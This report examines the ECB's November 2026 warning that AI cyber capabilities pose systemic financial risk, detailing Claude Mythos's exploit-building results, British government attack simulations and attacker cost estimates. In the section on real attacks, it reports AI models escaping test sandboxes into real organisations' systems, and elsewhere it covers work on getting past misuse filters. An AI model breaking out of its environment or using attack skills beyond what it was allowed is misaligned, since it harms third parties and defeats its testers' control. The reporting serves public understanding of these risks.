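# The ECB Vice-President's warning of November 2026 that AI cyber capabilities pose systemic risks

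## What Boris Vujčić said in Frankfurt on 16 November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, Boris Vujčić, Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB), spoke at the opening of the 29th Frankfurt Euro Finance Week, a yearly conference for bankers, investors and regulators. He warned that AI models' cyber capabilities are improving so quickly that the risks have consequences for the whole financial system. He said that banks' reliance on a few outside technology companies also has consequences for the whole system.

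Vujčić gave the speech, the ECB's *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026), to the conference by video. The Austrian press agency APA described the cyber passage in detail in trend's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026), quoting in German translation from a text the ECB had released in advance.

Vujčić had become vice-president less than six months earlier, on 1 June 2026, according to the Frankfurt School's short biography *Boris Vujčić*. Before that, he had been governor of the Croatian National Bank since 2012 and had overseen Croatia's entry into the euro in 2023. The vice-president also sits on the General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole and can issue warnings about them.

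### The ECB's two roles and the meaning of "systemic"

Besides keeping prices stable, the ECB monitors financial stability. Its economists look for weaknesses that could spread from one part of the financial system to the rest, and they publish their findings twice a year in the *Financial Stability Review*. The November edition comes out in the week of the Frankfurt conference, and the vice-president's speech there serves as a preview.

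The ECB's other job is to supervise banks. It directly supervises the large banks of the euro area, which it calls significant institutions, while national authorities supervise most of the smaller ones. European banking supervision comprises the ECB and the national supervisors of the participating countries, according to the description that accompanies the ECB's *Remaining vigilant in a changing risk environment* (2026). A supervisor can ask an individual bank what it is doing about a problem and press it to do more, whereas the *Review* mostly offers analysis and warnings. Vujčić spoke about risks to the whole financial system, but the supervisors had already acted on the same worry. According to Global Relay's *ECB urges eurozone banks to step up action on AI-enabled cyber threats*, they had given banks until 31 October 2026, sixteen days before the speech, to submit plans.

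Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system disrupts the whole and harms the wider economy. If thieves empty some accounts at one bank and the bank reimburses the customers, the damage is not systemic. It becomes systemic if, for instance, the bank can no longer make payments, other banks that were waiting for the money run short, and depositors elsewhere start to worry about their own banks. At the 2025 conference, Vujčić's predecessor, Luis de Guindos, said that leverage (investing with borrowed money), opacity and complex links between institutions can together form the mix that "turns a localised shock into a systemic crisis" (de Guindos, 2025, *Financial stability in the euro area*). He was talking about private investment funds, but anyone who calls a cyber risk systemic also has to show how the damage could spread beyond the first victim.

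### How an attacker gets in

Understanding the cyber passage requires some knowledge of how attacks work. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in how it is set up, that an attacker could use. To do harm, the attacker also needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, for example to read data or take control of a machine. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it issues an update, called a patch, to remove it.

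The patch protects only those customers who install it. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, work out where the flaw was, and build an exploit against everybody who has not yet updated. A bank that must first test the patch on old, interlocking systems stays open to attack in the meantime. Its safety therefore depends a good deal on whether it can install the patch before an attacker builds an exploit, which until recently was slow work for specialists.

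Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in a speech on 3 June 2026, which the ECB published, that sophisticated attacks had until very recently required deep technical expertise, but that AI now vastly improves what malicious actors can do. The immediate cause of concern was Claude Mythos, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) from the American company Anthropic. According to Politis' *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*, Elderson said Mythos could turn patches back into usable vulnerabilities far faster than before and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own into a serious attack. Vujčić's warning was about the cyber capabilities of such models, meaning their ability to find software flaws, attack computer systems and defend them.

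### The cyber passage, claim by claim

**Systemic implications.** Vujčić opened by saying that the rapid progress in AI models' cyber capabilities brings risks with systemic effects. APA's German translation says that the risks "have" these effects, not that they "could have" them. The translator may have dropped a "could" from the English, but this seems unlikely because the translation keeps the hedges in a later sentence, which says that AI *could* help attackers and banks *may* face higher costs.

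"Systemic implications" here refers to how far the damage would reach if the risk materialised. Vujčić did not say in that sentence that an AI-assisted attack had already shaken the financial system, or that one was likely to. APA's account of the passage includes no probabilities, loss figures or specific incidents.

**Reliance on a few technology providers.** Vujčić said that the same held for the high concentration among third-party providers, the outside companies that supply banks with critical services, especially information and communication technology. Cloud computing is the usual example. If many banks depend on the same few companies, one failure or successful attack at a provider can disrupt all of those banks at once. A risk is systemic only if it can spread beyond the first victim, and a shared provider is one way for that to happen. This danger differs from that of an AI-equipped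 attacker because a provider can also fail through its own mistake. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers both how financial firms manage technology risk and how authorities oversee the critical providers.

AI is also part of this second claim. Vujčić named greater dependence on a small number of technology companies as one of the new weaknesses that come with the use of AI across the financial sector. A bank that builds its work around another company's AI model adds a supplier, and it has few such suppliers to choose from.

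Vujčić said without qualification that increasingly capable and autonomous AI systems increase the scale, speed and sophistication of cyberattacks. An autonomous system can carry out the steps of a task without a person directing each one. This could help attackers exploit flaws before they are patched, because such a system can try many targets at once, start analysing a patch within an hour of its release, and pursue combinations of small flaws that a human team would not have found worth the time. He was describing the attacks, not how many of them succeed, which also depends on defence, since banks can use the same technology to look for their own flaws.

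Vujčić said that social engineering attacks, which trick people into actions such as revealing a password or unknowingly installing malicious software, are also becoming more effective. Patches do little to stop these attacks, because a convincing message can get a password out of an employee even when all of the bank's software is up to date.

**The balance between attackers and defenders.** This is where Vujčić came closest to saying that more attacks will succeed, and where he hedged most. He said the balance of power could move towards the attackers, at least in the short term, because financial institutions may face higher costs and tighter constraints when they use AI for defence. The argument depends on the two sides working under different conditions, not on AI being better at breaking in than at keeping others out. A criminal can take an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone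 can download, run and modify, and use it the same day, while a bank has to pay for its tools, test them, and satisfy its own risk managers and its supervisor before it gives an AI system access to the machines that hold customers' money. On the day of the speech the ECB also published a study of this asymmetry, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) summarises the study in similar terms, contrasting cheaper and faster attacks with higher costs of protection.

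By saying "at least in the short term", Vujčić left open what happens later. Costs may fall, and rules that slow banks down can change. He did not say that the balance would shift back, or give a date by which it might.

**The gains from AI.** Vujčić also acknowledged, with emphasis, that growing use of AI in finance offers considerable opportunities for efficiency, and he did not advise banks to stay away from it. Banks evidently see the benefits too. In the speech of 3 June, Elderson reported that more than 85% of the banks under European supervision use AI, and added that responsible use can improve their risk management and IT security.

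### The rest of the speech

Most of Vujčić's speech at the conference dealt with money, though someone who read only APA's report might think it was about hackers. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026), which outlines the whole speech for the Swedish business site Realtid, gives the cyber threat three sentences, at the end of a part on private credit and investment funds. Paul Hannon's report for Dow Jones, published by Morningstar as *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), doesn't mention the cyber threat.

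Vujčić's key message was that "Europe needs more market-based finance", meaning that companies, especially young ones, should raise more of their money from investors and funds and less from banks. Vujčić said that stronger safeguards must accompany the larger role for these non-banks. The ECB had been watching most of the risks in the coming *Review* for some time, Vujčić said, but "two stand out very prominently compared to the situation a year ago", namely developments in artificial intelligence and government debt.

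Vujčić began his remarks on artificial intelligence with how it is financed. He put the total investment of the leading American technology companies at $5.5 trillion by 2030. More and more of the money is borrowed, some of it through what he called "opaque off-balance-sheet financing structures". Some of the investment is circular, with chipmakers and cloud companies investing in AI laboratories that then commit to buying their chips and services. New share listings by technology companies could exceed their dot-com peak relative to the size of the American economy, and Vujčić noted that past surges of that kind have often coincided with market peaks.

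Vujčić was also worried about government debt. AI companies and governments seek money from the same investors, so heavy borrowing by AI companies could raise governments' interest costs or crowd out other investment. European bond yields had already risen sharply since the start of the war between the United States and Iran. According to Colliander, Vujčić also said that large Japanese investors may reduce their holdings of euro area government bonds if interest rates rise in Japan.

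On the market risk, Vujčić described how losses would spread if investors changed their minds about AI and prices fell abruptly. Savers would pull money out of investment funds, and the funds would have to sell assets to pay them, pushing prices down further. This would affect ordinary households because a growing share of their savings sits in funds that have bought heavily into AI. The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026) put this point near the top. Vujčić's remedies included withdrawal terms that better fit what a fund holds, larger cash buffers at money market funds and possible limits on borrowing by hedge funds.

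In the published accounts, the cyber passage is much less detailed than this. It identifies shared providers as a channel for risk, and the only remedy Colliander mentions is that the ECB's supervisors had asked banks to strengthen their defences. Vujčić asserted that AI-driven cyber risk is systemic, but the case for that claim has to come from elsewhere. The brevity does not show how little or how much he cares about the subject, since the coverage is three sentences in a newspaper and a speech to financiers will naturally focus on finance.

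### What was new since November 2025

The conference speeches are easy to compare from year to year. De Guindos had spoken at every opening session since joining the ECB, always just before the *Review* appeared. His last speech there as vice-president was on 17 November 2025.

In that speech, de Guindos identified three main sources of vulnerability: financial markets open to sharp falls in prices, weak public finances in some advanced economies, and tariffs that were hurting companies that owed money to banks. He then devoted several paragraphs to private markets, which had grown to more than €700 billion in the euro area, compared with roughly €30 trillion of assets in its banks. He mentioned AI once, saying that markets were exposed to possible shocks to the "AI-related business models" of a handful of large American technology firms. He did not mention cyberattacks or banks' dependence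 on technology providers. He came closest with a general statement that geopolitical tensions were making rare but damaging events more likely.

By November 2026, AI had gone from half a sentence about share prices to one of the two risks that stood out, and cyber risk was now included as part of it. According to Colliander's outline, Vujčić described a change in the character of AI risk, with more frequent cyberattacks alongside the shift to debt, more concentrated exposures and faster adoption.

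ECB supervisors were already working on the subject a year earlier. The day after de Guindos spoke, and in the same city, Supervisory Board member Tuominen (2025) gave a speech titled *Improving banks' resilience to hybrid threats*. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, and the term usually covers cyberattacks. Commerzbank organised the conference with the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. By November 2026, the vice-president was treating the matter as a risk to the stability of the whole system, driven by AI.

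The change had begun before Vujčić arrived. By May 2026, GDN Online reported, de Guindos was urging banks to invest more in cybersecurity because new models such as Mythos can find flaws in software, and the ECB had been questioning banks for weeks about their preparations. The ECB's financial stability work changed more slowly. The press briefing for the spring edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) mentions "ever-present cyber threats" at the end of a point about disruption to international trade, below the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

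### The following weeks

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) came out two days after the speech, and its overall assessment put the same risks first as Vujčić had. 刘 and 单 (2026), in *欧洲央行：欧元区金融稳定前景承压*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the ECB named the valuations of AI companies, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions as the risks weighing on the outlook. In a statement with the press release, Vujčić said that risks to stability were still elevated and that banks were resilient, with weaknesses more pronounced at some non-banks. Safeguards against system-wide risk are also less developed for non-banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

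The ECB returned to cyber risk further inside the *Review*. According to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), it repeated that more capable and autonomous AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. It also explained the constraints on defenders that Vujčić had mentioned, listing the price of frontier models, limits from banks' own governance, and decisions slowed by regulation. The ECB linked cyber risk to the wider financial system more explicitly, warning that heavy reliance on a concentrated group of providers could let a single incident spread across institutions. It also cited a considerable rise in publicly disclosed cyberattacks in recent years. This is some evidence of a growing threat, but disclosures can also rise because victims report more, and a trend over several years must have begun before the models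 that worried supervisors in 2026 existed.

On the day of publication, some press coverage focused on the cyber part. Journal du Net's *La BCE plaide pour une coopération accrue face aux cyberattaques* (2026) reported an ECB call for closer cooperation against cyberattacks. In Croatia, tportal's *Vujčić upozorava na sve ozbiljniju prijetnju u Europi* (2026) reported Vujčić as saying that Europe must prepare better, amid break-ins and data leaks at large companies and public bodies.

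The strongest warning came from ECB President Christine Lagarde on 20 November, at the Frankfurt European Banking Congress, another conference that week. She said the one worry "that keeps me awake, and many of you awake as well" was "AI applied together with cyber threat". EconoTimes, which took the remark from Reuters, presented it as her biggest immediate concern for global finance. She described the attackers as anonymous and hard to trace, and suggested that "toxic states" might be paying some of them.

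Lagarde's remark about lost sleep is slightly at odds with the *Review* of two days earlier, which put valuations and debt first. The two can be reconciled if the *Review* ranked risks by what the data show. An economist who does that will put an overpriced market near the top, because prices, debts and fund holdings can be measured. An attack by unknown people through an unknown flaw offers much less to measure, and may be frightening for that reason. But the remark is evidence only of what Lagarde fears, not that the fear is well founded.

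Vujčić returned to financial stability on 2 December, in the ECB's *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world* (2026). Macroprudential policy means rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole rather than each bank separately. The emphasis in EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026) is again on AI valuations, public finances and the weaknesses of non-banks. It reports that the ECB wants to keep banks' capital buffers and the limits on borrowers in place, with room to adjust them. These buffers can absorb the losses from a market crash or a costly theft, but banks need working backups and a practised recovery plan to restore a payment system that has stopped working.

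## Claude Mythos: what the model could do and who was allowed to use it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. During testing, the company had found that the general-purpose model could break into software far better than earlier models could, though Anthropic had not trained it to do so. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This made the news worse for bank supervisors, because any laboratory that built a better programming model might also produce a better hacking model.

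Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Since June, it has also offered each version to the public as Fable, the same model with filters meant to stop people using it for attacks.

### Anthropic's own tests

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described the flaw and demonstrated it. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, beginning with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy read the results and discarded those that were correct but trivial.

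The researchers looked mainly for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, because a model might have memorised published flaws during training.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, it reported that the model had found thousands of software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Security contractors checked 198 of the findings by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the remaining findings were as accurate, the model had found over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The remaining findings may be somewhat less accurate, since Anthropic sent the most serious-looking flaws for checking first.

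Some of the flaws were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model found it in a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, which was not very dangerous, had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, even though researchers had tested FFmpeg more thoroughly than almost any other software. Banks run a lot of old software, and decades of use do not guarantee that it is safe.

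A model that only finds flaws mostly helps defenders, because the software's maker can fix what it finds. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. The researchers repeated an experiment in which Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to build exploits for flaws in one component of the Firefox browser and had succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more attempts.

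The 181 successes include repeated exploits of the same Firefox flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary by the security company Adaptive Security, the model built working exploits for four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. Firefox's makers had patched the flaws in the browser's next version.

Another of Anthropic's tests produced a much lower success rate. The researchers ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst failure it could cause on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets, or about one in 700. Two earlier models got no further than the third step, which each reached once. In this test the model had to find the flaws itself, whereas in the Firefox experiment it started from flaws that someone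 had already found.

Starting from a known flaw is easier, and an attacker who works backwards from a patch does exactly that. Anthropic had tested this by June. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. When this took weeks, a bank that needed two weeks to test and install a patch had a fair chance of finishing before attackers had a working exploit.

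The attacker may not need much skill either. Carlini and colleagues described how Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

One finding is relevant to Vujčić's other worry, the shared providers. Cloud companies run many customers' systems on the same physical machine and use a program called a virtual machine monitor to keep them separate. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of these programs that would make it easy for a hostile customer to crash the host machine, which could also take down other customers' systems. The model failed to build an exploit that did more than crash the machine, so the test did not show that one customer could access another's data.

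### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023 and tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

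Each of those exercises tests one skill, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power would probably have done better.

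The network had no staff watching for intruders and no software to detect and block them, and the model was not penalised for steps that would have set off alarms. The exercise also began after the attacker had gained a foothold. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to build simulations with active defences, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy a test to show differences between the best models.

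On balance, the test probably overstates how easily Mythos could take over a large bank. Such a bank employs people to watch its network and can cut off a machine that behaves strangely, although it also runs more old software than the simulation did and has thousands of employees whom an attacker might trick into providing the foothold. The test may be a better guide to what would happen at a small supplier with access to the bank.

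Some officials went well beyond this evidence. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in June that AI of the Mythos class "can be used to destroy the financial system", as quoted in The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). AISI had shown that a model could take over one undefended network in three out of ten attempts. Georgieva's claim depends on the further assumptions that the model can also beat a bank's defenders and that the damage would spread from that bank to others.

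### Newer models

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos version.

With only ten attempts each, luck could explain a gap between three and six. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined many cyber tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. It also noticed that people were comparing GPT-5.5 with two different versions of Mythos: an early internal version and the much stronger one given to Anthropic's partners. This probably explains why some people thought Mythos was nothing special.

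AISI also measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI had estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either estimate predicted. AISI was unsure whether progress had sped up or the two models' results were a one-off jump.

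In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model for general use. SecurityWeek reported that it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic presented this as deliberate, since it had avoided training the model on attacks. The lack of such training cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for attacks either. Still, defenders would want a model on general sale to be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

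Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. Six days before Vujčić spoke, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 had improved again at finding flaws. By December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released Gemini 4. AISI's comparison in May came too early to include either, so it doesn't show which company's model is now the most dangerous in the wrong hands.

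### AI in real attacks

Criminals and spies were using AI before Mythos existed. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025, it reported a more ambitious operation by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used the same tool against about thirty targets, including technology companies, government agencies and financial institutions, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The AI also made things up, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

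The group broke into only a few of its thirty targets, and nobody knows how many it would have managed without AI. The case is better evidence for what Vujčić said about scale. A small team was able to attack thirty organisations because software did most of the work.

Two AI companies have also broken into other organisations by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an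 early version of Opus 4.6. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

These accidents partly fill the gap AISI had pointed out, because the victims were real organisations, not simulated ones. The January case is more worrying for banks, since Opus 4.6 got in despite being much weaker than Mythos. But the models were running without the filters Anthropic puts on its public products, and an organisation that a model reaches by mistake may be far less well defended than a bank.

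### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before other companies had equally capable models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was a main reason for the restriction. They were most worried that it could combine partial results into a complete attack.

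The first members were large technology, cybersecurity and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Adaptive Security reports that JPMorgan, the largest American bank, was among them.

A bank has good reason not to publish the flaws in its own systems, and the flaws Anthropic described publicly were in software that many organisations share. Three of the FFmpeg flaws, for instance, had patches by the time of the announcement. Such fixes benefit banks everywhere, including those that have never used Mythos. JPMorgan also gained the chance to search for flaws in the programs that only it runs.

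AISI has since tried something similar on its own systems, using several frontier models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its cloud platform. It reported that its staff found and fixed several real problems.

### What euro area banks could use

In April, a euro area bank outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview. It could use the models on general sale, such as Opus 4.6, which had found 112 flaws in Firefox, all of them real. But Opus 4.6 could hardly build exploits, so a bank could not use it to find out which of its own flaws a Mythos-class attacker could exploit. Supervisors were in an awkward position too, because the ECB spent the spring asking banks how they were preparing for the model while the most detailed public evidence about it came from an American company and a British institute. In mid-June, The Next Web was still writing of Europe's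 "struggle" to get access.

By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, available everywhere from early June. Separate AI systems monitor each conversation, and when they detect a request related to hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that outside testers found no universal way round these filters in more than 1,000 hours of trying, though AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. European banks could now use the new model for ordinary programming, but the filters blocked the uses that mattered most for testing their defences.

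They soon lost access. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own employees, and that it could be sure of complying only by shutting everyone out. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company later restored these two.

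Access widened over the following months. From July, anyone could use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, and from September they could also use Fable 5.1. This helps a bank check programs it wrote itself, but is much less useful for software from outside suppliers, which usually comes without source code. Opus 5 still refused to search for flaws in software without the source code. It also refused penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see whether it can be breached. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5 also cost less than half as much as the Preview, and Mythos 5.2 cost a fifth less than Mythos 5.

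On 30 November, two weeks after Vujčić's speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and on making its models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic gives its next model only to vetted users, whether a bank is on the list will matter even more than it did in April.

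### Was it right to hold the model back?

The case for restricting access is that confirming, reporting and patching thousands of flaws takes time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. If the model had been on sale that day, attackers could have used it to look for the rest. Carlini and colleagues did not expect defenders to need this protection permanently. They compared Mythos to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but defenders now rely on them.

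The restriction was useful only while nobody else had such a model. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's first result in AISI's tests. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in those tests, according to The Decoder. At that lag they would have caught up between August and November, though AISI warned that the figure did not predict how soon they would match Mythos itself. Anthropic had also promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it, so a flaw reported on 7 April would become public by 20 August. The head start was probably long enough to patch many of the most widely used programs, but some banks would still not have installed all the patches.

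The banks outside Glasswing had a reasonable complaint. The programme fixed software they shared with everyone else, but nobody could use Mythos to search their own code. Each patch also gave them another tight deadline, because they learned of the flaw at the same time as criminals did, while banks inside the programme might know about it before the patch came out.

This supports a longer list of vetted users, not selling the model to everyone. Anthropic moved in that direction during the year. A longer list also adds risk, because each additional organisation is another place from which an attacker could steal access, and a company that checks thousands of applicants will sometimes approve the wrong one. I would be surprised, though, if a supervised euro area bank were among the riskier applicants.

 

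A longer list would not solve the problem of dependence. In June, a decision in Washington cut off access to Fable 5 for banks that Anthropic was willing to serve. American customers lost it too, but they could raise the matter with their own government. A euro area bank that had built its defences around the model would have had to replace it overnight, without knowing when it might return.

### Lagarde's comparison with nuclear weapons

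Christine Lagarde raised the shutdown five days later, on 17 June, at a conference in Venice. She called it a clear reminder of Europe's "profound vulnerability" in AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*, and said the continent depended heavily on systems from a few companies in one country. The ECB would write to the heads of banks to make sure they were ready for AI attacks and understood that this would take serious investment.

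She also said the world ultimately needs some form of global governance for AI, similar to the non-proliferation agreements that kept it safe at the height of the Cold War, as reported in 信報財經新聞's *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*. Under the main agreement of that kind, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, accepted inspections, and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

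The comparison is attractive because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaty while they were enemies, but AI models are harder to control than nuclear material. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. An AI model is a file, so once a company has published an open-weight model, people can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on private machines, and no inspector can get the copies back. Rules on training might still work, since training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in big data centres, which are hard to hide. But such rules would have to take effect before a dangerous model came out, and AISI's doubling times leave much less time to negotiate than diplomats had in the 1960s.

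Banks also need these models for defence, because a model that finds flaws, unlike a warhead, is among the best tools for removing the threat it creates. A treaty that only kept Mythos-class models out of most hands would leave euro area banks where they were in April. It would also make permanent the dependence that Lagarde complained about in the same speech, because the countries with the models would keep them and Europe would mostly go without. A treaty could instead follow the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Countries that agreed not to spread the most dangerous models could receive guaranteed access for defence, which neither a company nor a foreign government could withdraw at short notice. Lagarde did not go into such detail in the published accounts of the speech.

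She returned to the idea on 5 November, less than two weeks before Vujčić's speech. According to Radiocor's *Bce*, she hoped the United States and China would both join an international framework, and acknowledged that regulation reduces innovation and competitiveness. Her concerns now extended beyond bank security to privacy and AI that escapes human control. She wanted the framework in place as soon as possible, and in any case before an accident.

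## The ECB's study of whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The ECB published a fuller version of Vujčić's cyber argument, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, on the day of the speech. Wendelborn wrote it with Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus and Guido Pistorius, and it became one of three special features in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* two days later.

The study, by four authors, examined how recent progress in AI changes cyberattacks, banks' defences and the potential for wider financial disruption. According to EconoTimes, it used a public database of cyberattacks, downloaded on 10 November, and AI models' scores on cybersecurity tests, collected a day later. It also compared the models' costs. It concluded that AI could leave defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term.

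None of this evidence measures how often attacks on banks succeed. Test scores show what a model can do in an exercise, prices show what an attacker would pay, and the database leaves out most failed attacks. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on an argument about costs.

### The cost argument

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or code that a model reads or writes. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated that a complete attack takes about 100 million tokens. At the prices they used in July 2026, an attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and roughly $1,000 to $2,000 with GPT-5.5 and other frontier models of the time. With a cheap model like DeepSeek or Grok, it could cost only $50 to $100.

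Using Mythos can cost an attacker more than hiring an expert. AISI's simulated attack represented about 20 hours of expert work and allowed each model up to 100 million tokens. A price of $5,000 to $10,000 works out at $250 to $500 for each hour of expert work replaced, and some experts charge less. The attacker's main gain is not having to find an expert willing to commit a crime. With one of the cheap models, the price falls to between $2.50 and $5 an hour, provided the model can do the job.

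Lower prices make smaller victims worth attacking. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. At $7,500 an attempt, a criminal spends $750,000 for each success and will attack only victims who can yield more than that. At $75 an attempt, a success costs $7,500, and a small savings bank becomes worth attacking. The token price doesn't include the expense of laundering the money or the risk of arrest.

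Making attacks easier to attempt can also lead to more break-ins, even if each attempt is less likely to work. A skilled gang that makes ten attempts a year to break into banks, and succeeds in one of every twenty, breaks in once every two years on average. If AI lets the gang make a thousand clumsy attempts a year, of which one in a thousand succeeds, it breaks in once a year. Its success rate has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was, but the number of break-ins has doubled.

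Banks' costs do not fall in the same way. Aldasoro and colleagues note that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Attackers may therefore gain more from a new tool even if both sides adopt it at the same pace. A bank also has to pay for the most advanced models if it wants to find the flaws a well-equipped attacker would find. An attacker with a thousand possible victims can use a cheap model and move on to the next victim when it fails.

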